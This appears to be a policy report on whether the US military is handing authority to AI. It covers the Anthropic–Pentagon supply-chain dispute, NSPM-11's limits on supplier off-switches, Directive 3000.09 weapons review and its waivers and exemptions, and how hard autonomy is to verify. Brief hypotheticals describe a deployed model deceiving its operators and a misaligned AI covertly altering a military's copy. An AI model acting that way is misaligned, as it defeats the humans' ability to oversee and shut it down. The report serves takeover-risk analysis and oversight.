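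The name of a military AI office is a poor guide to whether AI systems have access to command networks. Newsroom America reports that the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, but the new name did not change any system's permissions.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The public learned most about the terms on which the US military uses frontier models from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to the Congressional Research Service, reports indicate that US forces used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the military was using its model, and officials began to worry that the company might try to limit uses it disliked.

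That same month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. According to Defense One (2026), a use of AI under such a term need only meet the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, not a special higher one. The order, as quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

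Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security work, but it refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 24 Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on February 26. These dates come from the later court opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

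On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude a company from defence contracts, which it can do when it judges that the company's products could expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from subcontracting work to it.

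Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but objected that frontier AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. On that reasoning, Anthropic could lift its restriction on this use once it judged its models reliable enough, so the restriction was never a permanent barrier to delegation.

According to JURIST's *US District Judge blocks government ban on Anthropic AI* (2026), officials answered that the military issues only lawful orders. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. It insisted anyway, arguing that the decision was not the company's to make. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as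 quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a court brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. The worry is reasonable, because a unit under fire can't wait while lawyers interpret a usage policy. But it supports buying from someone else more than it supports barring other contractors from using Anthropic in defence work. Anthropic also pointed out that the department was demanding up to six more months of Claude while calling it a danger, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

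Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The results conflict.

| Stage | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First order | March 26: temporarily blocks the government's measures | April 8: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: permanently blocks the designation | September 25: upholds the designation, 2–1 |
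| Main reason | Unlawful retaliation and denial of due process | The risk was the defense secretary's to judge |

In California, Judge Rita Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier by lawful means, MeriTalk reports. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In practice, the Pentagon has prevailed so far. Even after the March order in California, its technology chief maintained that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

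On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the department had skipped the notice Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

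Other companies reached agreements while Anthropic refused. xAI had a deal for classified systems by February 23, and OpenAI announced one on February 28, the day after Anthropic's deadline. The eight agreements of May allow "lawful operational use". Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that the department had released almost nothing else about them, and she requested the full text. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether any had received narrower language than the Pentagon offered Anthropic. The companies accepted the broad standard, but their contracts may also contain safeguards that outsiders haven't seen.

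### What contract terms reveal

A contract clause allowing "any lawful use" is weak evidence that a military is delegating authority to AI. Warren points out that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, so the clause permits them. But Hegseth ordered officials to put it in every AI contract, including those for software that writes meeting notes. Suppose the clause appears in 98 percent of contracts if a military is preparing to hand over authority and in 95 percent if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.03, so finding the clause in one more contract would hardly change an analyst's estimate.

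Anthropic's restrictions would not have been a good guide to which models had write access either. They covered weapons that attack by themselves and mass surveillance, so a model might have stayed within them while queuing orders, editing the common operating picture or sending unarmed drones around a province. Anthropic reportedly did not think its own losing bid to coordinate a drone fleet crossed its red line, which suggests that the restrictions allowed a good deal of write access.

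A contract would be much more informative if it described the model's permissions. Terms that let software release orders or pass tasks from machine to machine would be direct evidence of write access, while a clause requiring a named officer to sign each order would be evidence against it. A legislator who obtains the contracts should look for these terms as well as any ban on autonomous weapons. The legislator should also ask for the account permissions, because a contract may allow far more than administrators have switched on.

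The dispute deserves slightly more weight than the clause. The Pentagon gave up what Anthropic called its most widely deployed frontier model over two uses that the Pentagon said it did not intend. It may have wanted to keep those options open, or it may have objected on principle to a supplier setting limits. The episode has probably also made future disputes harder to see, because any supplier that watched Anthropic lose its contracts has a strong reason to raise objections privately or not at all.

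### Who can switch the model off

The argument about suppliers soon became presidential policy. NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI and national security that President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on. They must also ensure that neither can materially modify the system "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The same paragraph of the memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

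As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report them to the president's advisers.

The scope of the ban on disabling is not entirely clear. In the memorandum, the words about government approval come after "materially modify" and may apply only to modification. If so, a company would be forbidden even to have the ability to switch the system off. The accompanying fact sheet applies "without prior approval" to disabling, degrading and modifying alike, which would let a company keep an off switch as long as it could not use it without the government's approval. The difference would matter in an emergency, because a company could switch the system off at the government's request only under the fact sheet's reading.

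Suppose a developer discovers, while testing its own copy, that the model an army is using deceives its operators during long tasks. With a remote switch, the developer could disable the army's copy that afternoon. Under NSPM-11, it would first have to persuade an official, which might take an hour, or weeks if the official suspected the company of pursuing a political quarrel. That suspicion is easier to imagine after the events of 2026. The developer may also be best placed to notice the problem, since it knows how it trained the model and can compare its behaviour across many customers.

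The clause therefore removes, or at least slows, one way of shutting a model down. But a remote off switch would also be dangerous. A hacker who gained access to it could shut down an army's AI as an invasion began, and a company executive could use it to overrule an elected government. A misaligned AI working inside the company might use the same connection to alter the military's copy. Requiring government approval for changes would help prevent this if someone examined each update before approving it.

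On balance, the clause makes the chain of command more secure against companies but not against the model. It establishes that companies may not control the system. The controllability requirement should establish who must control it, but doesn't quite do so. NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", without specifying how quickly people must be able to act or over what channel. A military could arguably meet the definition with a dashboard for monitoring and a telephone number for ordering corrections.

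The same text defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which suggests that its drafters did not regard software as a link in it. A model that could send orders would fit that definition poorly, because crews would have to treat its orders as though they came from the officer who set its goal. In a battle, nobody may be able to tell which of 300 orders that officer intended.

The memorandum also gave agencies 120 days to update their buying procedures so they could quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers, which would make it easier to replace a suspect model. But it gave them the same deadline to begin sharing models across separate secure networks, which could put copies of one model in many places. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

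NSPM-11 would still allow a better arrangement. The government could give the switch to at least two of its own officials outside the unit that uses the model, and require suppliers to report dangerous behaviour within hours. It could also decide in advance that a credible report from the developer would, by default, suspend the model's write access until someone had investigated. During the suspension, commanders would still receive the model's summaries but not its orders.

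## Waivers and exemptions from weapons review

The last of the four proposed signals is a decision to let a weapon skip the approvals that Directive 3000.09 requires. A few senior Pentagon officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before developers build them and again before troops use them. This review comes earlier than rules of engagement and network permissions, which govern what a military may do with a system it already has.

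A decision to waive weapons review for an AI system, or to exempt the system from it, is relevant to takeover risk only if the system could direct force widely, such as an agent that assigns tasks to armed drones in many units.

### The two approvals

Suppose the Army wants an agent that directs 60 armed drones against rocket launchers, including launchers that no officer has picked out. Army staff would first use the directive's one-page flow chart to check whether the review applies. If they were unsure, they could ask a working group with members from seven Pentagon offices.

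The first approval comes before formal development, which for smaller projects begins after a review of the preliminary design. Three officials must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior officer in the armed forces. The second approval comes before fielding, which means any operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises and experiments. For this approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and maintenance, replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

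The Department of Defense lists seven points that the officials must verify at each stage. These are the most relevant to human control:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Stopping | The system will end an attack or ask an operator if it cannot stay within the intended time and area | Operators have clear procedures for switching functions off |
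| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover enemy interference and show that staff can reprogram the system quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

The first approval is mostly about plans and the second about results. Together they would seriously examine the Army's agent, especially whether people could stop it. But none of the 14 points covers whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or how many units will run copies of it. Passing the review is therefore weak evidence that a frontier model inside a weapon is aligned.

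A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference. Frontier models change several times a year, and if a developer replaced the agent's model with a newer one, the Army's staff could argue for or against a new review.

As of 2019, no weapon was "known to have gone through" senior review, according to a Congressional Research Service report quoted by Lawfare, a site on law and national security. Lawfare, writing after the directive's 2023 revision, found no evidence that this had changed. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them.

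The word "known" allows for secret reviews. Programmes may also have kept to the kinds of weapon that need no review. Either way, outsiders have no record of how often officials approve weapons, refuse them or waive the review, so they would have little to compare a first public waiver with.

### Four ways round the review

A waiver is the most visible way to avoid senior review, but a military has three others.

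| Route | Example | Does the decision trigger a notice to Congress? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiver | The deputy secretary lets the Army's agent skip both approvals | Yes, within 30 days |
| Exemption | The Army presents the agent as a defence for its own drones | No |
| Definition | The Army classifies the agent as planning software, not a weapon | No |
| Weak reviewing office | The officials approve the agent, but nobody had time to examine the tests | No |

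Any of the four officials who share the two reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver "in cases of urgent military need", so a service that wants one must first persuade one of those officials to ask. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set a time limit.

A waiver covers only the two approvals and the points that officials verify for them. Other parts of the directive still require realistic testing and a legal review, but no senior official has to confirm that the tests happened or that operators can switch the system off.

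A waiver can be justified, for example when a fleet suddenly faces a new kind of drone boat and may need a countermeasure within weeks. Scope and duration help to distinguish such a waiver from a more worrying one. Urgent need could easily explain six months' permission for one weapon against one threat, but not open-ended permission for orchestration software across several services.

Militaries can also hand over takeover-relevant authority by less visible routes, so the absence of a broad waiver is only weak evidence that they haven't. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 percent of militaries handing over such authority would issue a broad waiver, and 4 percent of the rest would. An analyst who initially saw a 5 percent chance that a military was handing over this authority would raise that estimate to about 21 percent after seeing a waiver, but lower it only to 4.2 percent after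 seeing none.

### Exempt classes and missing definitions

Four classes of weapon need no senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons that are not intended to work autonomously in any mode. The second is autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The third and fourth are supervised autonomous weapons that attack equipment, either to defend bases and crewed vehicles or to defend drones and other uncrewed craft.

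The exemption for bases and crewed vehicles is fairly narrow. It covers local defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. A base defence that also sent drones to hunt rocket crews 20 kilometres away would probably fall outside it.

The exemption for protecting drones is looser, because the directive does not limit it to local defence or to intercepting an attack. On a broad reading, it could cover an escort drone that attacks an air-defence battery deep in enemy territory because the battery threatens the drones under escort. An operator would still have to be able to intervene, and the target would have to be equipment, though there are often people inside the equipment. As armies send out more drones, the exemption could cover a growing share of their attacks even if its wording doesn't change.

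The Pentagon's buying rules must require staff to document internally why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. Commanders must also make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that would need approval. For example, if a unit switched a drone from attacking targets chosen by an operator to finding its own, the commander would need approval for the change and would also be responsible for noticing it.

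A system can avoid weapons review if it falls outside the definition of a weapon. Unless the Pentagon adopts CSIS's proposal to treat targeting software as a weapon, the Army could call its agent a planning aid, and the review flow chart would not apply to it.

The definition of a "major" AI system creates a similar gap in a newer programme. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, a Pentagon team must assess the department's major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a legal commentary on the yearly defence acts. They point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. For example, an agent that let 40 officers direct ten thousand drones would not count as major.

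### Reviewers with less capacity

Because the senior officials don't test weapons themselves, they depend partly on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the Director's office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work. The office has a seat on the directive's working group and evaluates whether the autonomous weapons on its oversight list were tested rigorously.

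Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office in May 2025. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of both armed services committees (U.S. Senate, 2026). The number of programmes per post therefore rose from about 2.1 to 5.8. The letter draws on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Some staff told the auditors that they now had programmes outside their expertise.

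GAO was also concerned that the services might be using fast-track prototyping to avoid operational testing. Only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one fast route were on the office's list. Directive 3000.09 still requires senior review before a prototype is used operationally, regardless of how the military bought it. But the reviewing officials would then be relying on tests run mostly by the service that wants the weapon.

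Hegseth's order estimated savings of more than $300 million a year, and the department described the cuts as removing redundancy. The legislators wrote that they had received no analysis to support this. The cuts covered testing of weapons of every kind, so they are poor evidence of a plan to delegate force to AI. They matter more as a reason to put less trust in later weapons approvals.

A second study, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, examined how the Pentagon carries out its "Responsible AI" policy. Auditors compared guidance with practice, spoke to officials, and looked at selected uses of AI, including automatic target recognition and agents. The department had reported 378 uses in all, so the selection illustrates problems without showing how common they are.

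GAO found that the Pentagon's AI office had trouble with staffing and with coordinating the many organisations involved. As of February, the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). There were 378 reported uses, or 126 for each person in that office. GAO recommended that the AI office address its staffing needs and define who does what in its forum for resolving problems and how often the forum meets.

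The unfilled posts do not in themselves leave a gap in senior review, because the division does not approve weapons. A change in reporting lines may matter more. In August 2025 the department moved the AI office from under the deputy secretary to under the research under secretary. That official now oversees the office responsible for spreading AI through the military and also gives one of the three approvals an autonomous weapon needs before development.

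The Department of War's memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (June 29, 2026) put one manager in charge of most drone programmes and of "swarming software". The manager decides when programmes advance, revises their safety standards and oversees their operational testing. The under secretary for policy still leads on policy but must coordinate any policy on unmanned systems with the manager.

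The manager also has an executive board. The deputy secretary chairs it, and its required members include every senior reviewer except the under secretary for policy. So the official who can waive the review, and three of the four who conduct it, help direct the programme that would benefit from a waiver. The memo doesn't cancel senior review, and it lets the manager halt the fielding of any system. A manager with doubts about an agent could stop it everywhere with one order, which would be an advantage over scattered programmes, but the manager's main task is to deliver drones quickly.

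### Orders to go faster

The pressure for speed comes from senior leaders. The Department of War's January AI strategy (2026) requires its leading projects to show progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research. It gave each project six months to hold a first demonstration with its intended users, and gave every service, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three follow-on projects of its own.

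The strategy includes the line "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted by Basumallik and colleagues. It's unclear whether "alignment" here means the behaviour of AI models, which would make the line a remarkable statement of priorities, or agreement among Pentagon offices, which would make it a fairly ordinary complaint about bureaucracy.

The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Hegseth called the board a "SWAT team" and placed it under the under secretary for research, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He listed testing among the barriers that the department would now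 treat as operational risks.

Read literally, the board's power to waive non-statutory requirements would cover senior review, which rests on a Pentagon directive and not on an act of Congress. The power could also reasonably be read to exclude it, since the directive has its own waiver procedure and reserves the decision for the deputy secretary. The law requires notice to Congress of a waiver "under" Directive 3000.09, and Pentagon lawyers might argue that this does not include a waiver from the board. There is no public evidence that the board has used its power this way. A legislator could find out by asking for a list of every requirement the board has waived.

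Hegseth applied the same approach to defence against drones in a memo of September 28. The memo told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). It also ordered a single process that would cut network-security approvals for tested systems from months to days or weeks. Part of the memo could improve reviews, because a central task force will keep shared hazard assessments for reviewers to use.

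Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance dated November 5. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The new text also dropped a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with a particular deputy general counsel. A footnote explains that the correction removed references to that lawyer's post, and completed legal reviews still go to the general counsel's office by another path, so the deletion is less alarming than it looks out of context.

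The counter-drone orders are weak evidence of delegation that could matter for a takeover, because a supervised weapon that shoots down drones over a base can't seize anything and is exempt from senior review anyway. The incentive they create is more troubling, since blocking a system now triggers a report on the risk of blocking it, but approving a bad system doesn't trigger any report. If Hegseth extended that rule to orchestration software or attack drones, reviewers might still sign the forms but reject almost no systems.

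### What the Pentagon must report to Congress

Three successive defence acts have required the Pentagon to report on how it applies the directive.

| Defence act | What triggers a report | What the defence committees receive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiscal 2024, section 251 | A change to the directive | A briefing within 30 days on the change and the reasons for it |
| Fiscal 2025, section 1066 | The calendar, every year to the end of 2029 | A report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any that received waivers |
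| Fiscal 2026, section 1061 | A waiver | A written notice within 30 days |

The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, according to the text of *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The duty also covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon could not avoid it by renumbering the policy. Because the duty is statutory, the Barrier Removal Board can't waive it.

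The law requires the Pentagon to send the notice to the committees but not to publish it, so even an unclassified notice may not become public. Basumallik and colleagues recommended watching for disclosures about waivers, but their July commentary cites no notice, and none appears to have become public since.

They also found that the law requires the Pentagon to state how long it expects a waiver to last, but not to tell Congress if it extends the waiver. A six-month waiver could therefore run for three years without Congress being told, and it might not appear in later yearly reports. They propose requiring an update whenever a waiver outlasts its expected term, and regular updates on any waiver with no end date.

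The three laws also don't require the Army to tell Congress at the time if it decides that its agent is exempt from review or is not a weapon. The yearly report might not reveal the decision either, since it covers lethal autonomous weapons and the Army would not have counted the agent as one. The Pentagon would have to notify Congress within 30 days only if it rewrote the directive itself.

### The revision due in September

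President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 required such a rewrite by September 3, 2026, and a review every year after that. No revised directive appears to have been published by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. Withholding the revision would break with past practice, because the 2023 directive is public. The defence committees should know which explanation is right, since a change to the directive would entitle them to a briefing.

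Expectations for the new text differ. Senator Gallego (2026) pointed to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked Hegseth in June how any revision that shortened testing would prevent accidents. Michael Horowitz, a former official whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, was less worried. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusted the military to prioritise reliable weapons and that the current directive could adapt to new technology. He still wanted Congress to require by law that humans make decisions about force.

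A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text doesn't support this if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, since the directive also covers weapons that a human only supervises. The official may have meant only that a person is always responsible, but officials could still say that after almost any revision of the directive.

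Versions of a weapons review policy can be compared by whose approval they require and what they exempt. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required approval from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but the 2023 version requires the vice chairman's. The number of exempt classes also rose from three to four. Length is a poor guide to strictness, since the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 in the 2023 rewrite without adding any major new limits, as Breaking Defense reported at the time.

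A new class of exempt weapons in the revised directive would be a stronger warning sign than most waivers. If the Pentagon exempted attack drones that an operator supervises, every such weapon could permanently skip senior review, and Congress would be entitled to one briefing instead of a notice for each. Moving the power to grant waivers from the deputy secretary to the drone portfolio manager would also be a serious sign, because the person responsible for delivering drones could then excuse them from review. A revision that added command software to the definition of a weapon would be reassuring, even if it also sped up the review process.

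### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could limit these choices by writing the review into law. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) proposes statutory requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons and military AI. Such requirements are more likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill, since Congress passes one almost every year. The House and Senate drafts for fiscal 2027 take different approaches.

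The House text would give the Pentagon a year from enactment to update its policy, compared with the 90 days in NSPM-11. The new policy would have to preserve human command responsibility and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force. Those procedures would help investigators after an accident, but the Pentagon would still decide who reviews a weapon beforehand.

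The Senate text is much more detailed. Besides the supervision and record-keeping rules that Liang described, it would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. NOTUS reports that it would also forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Planning attacks with AI would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the bill does not define.

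The Senate text doesn't directly address the existing waiver procedure, so Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive a review once its standards were law. If so, the Pentagon could set aside the stricter rules in the emergencies when it would most want to. Without a waiver, though, a fleet facing an unfamiliar weapon might have to wait for approvals that nobody had time to give. A clause that allowed short waivers, with a new notice to Congress for each renewal, would avoid both problems.

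Both texts were still committee drafts in July, when Basumallik and colleagues warned that the final provision might differ substantially from either.

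## Which signals the public can see

If the Pentagon waived a weapons review, it would have to notify Congress in writing. But an order letting drones attack without approval might exist only on a classified network, where no legislator or journalist would see it. What outsiders can learn therefore depends on which of the four changes a military makes and how it handles its records.

### Three levels of visibility

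Some information about military delegation to AI is public. Some is disclosed only to legislators or allies, who can ask questions about it but often can't repeat what they learn. The rest is secret, and outsiders learn of it only if someone leaks it, makes a mistake, or loses a weapon where an enemy can recover it.

| Signal | Usual level | What would reveal it | What the public sees meanwhile |
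| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rules of engagement that drop approval of each attack | Secret unless leaked | The order, or testimony from officers who worked under it | General phrases in policy and doctrine |
| Agents that assign tasks to many platforms | Published in outline, secret in detail | Logs showing how many tasks a person reviewed | Contest rules, demonstration videos, company advertising |
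| AI write access to command networks | Secret unless leaked, though legislators may obtain contracts | Account permissions, or a contract clause that lets software release orders | Press releases about which companies may work on classified networks |
| Waivers of weapons review | Disclosed to legislators | The notice to the defence committees | Nothing, unless a committee member speaks up |

Write access and standing permission to attack would be the most direct evidence that software controls military force, but they are also the hardest signals for the public to see.

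Disclosure to legislators can be incomplete and may not reach the public. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026, to write policy on advanced AI, including safeguards for human decision-making. As of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public material showing whether the committee existed, and the law did not require the Pentagon to tell Congress that it had created one. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, on what would happen if the Pentagon integrated advanced AI into its networks. The report could be the best official account yet of the network signal, but the law only requires that it go to congressional committees, not that it be published.

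Allies may see signs that legislators don't. A country whose pilots fly alongside American drones would want to know which drones can fire without human approval, but it would also have reasons to keep the answer secret.

### What each kind of source can show

| Source | What it can show | What it usually leaves out | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive or doctrine manual | Who must approve a type of weapon or strike | Orders for a particular operation | June 5, 2026: NSPM-11 orders an update to Directive 3000.09 |
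| Budget | How large a force the military wants | Which decisions software will make | Fiscal 2027: the Pentagon requests about $54 billion for DAWG |
| Tender | What the military wants software to be able to do | What commanders will later permit | January 13, 2026: the $100 million orchestrator contest opens |
| Exercise report | That a system worked on the day | Failures, and often who chose the targets | January 8, 2026: the Swarm Forge trial |
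| Audit | Whether an office follows its own rules | Anything the auditors didn't ask about | October 14, 2026: GAO's study of Responsible AI |
| Court filing | Terms and dates that the parties would rather not publish | Facts that don't affect the legal question | March 9, 2026: Anthropic sues the Pentagon |
| Leak | The text of an internal order | Context, and sometimes proof that it is genuine | December 2, 2026: a press report on the new drone command's planning memo |
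| Recovered weapon | Hardware and stored code | The crew's orders | July 6, 2026: the drone attack on Zaporizhzhia |
| Accident report | What a system did and which safeguards failed | Anything that hasn't yet gone wrong | June 13, 1960: the report on a fire at a nuclear missile site |

An outsider can compare two versions of a published directive word by word, but can't tell whether a secret document changes what the words mean. NSPM-11 announced that a classified annex would follow within 90 days, on what the White House called "sensitive national security issues". The annex might cover only intelligence sources, or it might cover weapons.

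Outsiders can learn more from a military budget if they also know the price of one weapon. In February 1958, Colonel Barney Oldfield, an American air-defence spokesman, told a business dinner that a nuclear-armed rocket called the Genie was worth a quarter of a million dollars. He repeated the figure in a press release the next year, and the Air Force reprimanded him. Officials feared that an adversary could use such prices and the total nuclear budget to estimate the size of the arsenal, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). The same method could help outsiders estimate how many drones one AI agent might direct, but not what the agent is allowed to order them to do.

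Leaks vary greatly in value. The planning memo for Autonomous Warfare Command gave outsiders a timetable, including a January 7, 2027, deadline for the Pentagon to send President Trump its choice of commander, Vincent reported. But it did not show who approves an attack. The leaks about Lavender were far more informative because they came from people who had approved attacks themselves.

Accident reports can contradict earlier assurances. On June 3, 1960, a missile site in New Jersey passed an inspection of how it handled and secured its nuclear warheads. Four days later a helium vessel burst, and fire engulfed one of the missiles. The Air Force's report on the accident was frank, but it was secret. An equally frank report on an AI system that sent drones to the wrong place could establish who had given the system authority to direct them. But such a report would come only after someone had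 been harmed or nearly harmed, and the military might classify the findings.

Outsiders have had their most direct look at autonomy in the Ukraine war through drone wreckage. On July 6, 2026, Russian drones hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian specialists concluded that no operator had guided the drones. The drones, about six in all, had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they transmitted no radio signals. They contained Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The minicomputer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so the specialists could view its stored terrain images and examine code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the drone could recognise and attack.

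The minicomputer would have proved little by itself. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) describes a Shahed drone that Ukrainians recovered in June 2025 with a camera and the same type of Nvidia processor. That drone reportedly also had a radio link to Russia, so an operator could have approved its target at the last moment. The missing antenna is much better evidence, because an operator can't give last-moment approval to a drone that can't receive messages.

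Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That may overstate the delegation. The specialists think an operator programs such a drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, where the drone picks out something to hit, such as propane tanks. If so, a person approved the attack on the station and the software chose the aim point. The software would have decided far more if the crew had told the drones to hit any fuel tank they found in the city, but the wreckage would look the same. The findings also come from one side in the war, and the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreck of the drone that killed the three civilians.

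### Why autonomy is hard to verify from outside

As with the Altius, the same drone may or may not wait for an operator's approval to attack. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) write in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, that switching between these modes could be as simple as changing a software setting. Even if inspectors read all the control software at an airbase and confirmed that every drone there waits for approval, a technician could upload a different version that night. For this reason, Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously. He also expects armed forces to reject such an inspection as far too intrusive.

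Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because they can measure something physical. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles told one type of missile from another by the neutrons it gave off. Unlike software, a warhead's neutron emissions can't be changed by editing a file. Cryptography may eventually offer something similar for AI, by proving which model produced an answer without revealing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which one such proof took 803 seconds for a language model that is small by current standards. That is too slow to check an attack as it happens, but it might be fast enough for an investigation afterwards.

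CSET's *AI Verification*, a 2021 report from a Georgetown University research centre, deals with two questions about a machine such as a drone: whether it contains AI, and which functions the AI could command. The distinction is useful because wiring is harder to change than software. If the computer that runs the AI isn't connected to the weapon's release mechanism, a software update alone can't let the AI fire the weapon. But many drones attack by flying into their targets, so any computer that can steer one can also attack with it.

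Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks after they happen. If an operator orders a drone to fire a missile at a truck, their scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The control station saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. Software turns this record into a hash, a short string of characters that would no longer match if anyone altered even one bit of the record.
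3. A tamper-resistant device of openly published design, which they call a "glass box", stores the hash and the time of the command. It sends both to a second glass box on the drone, which logs when the missile leaves.
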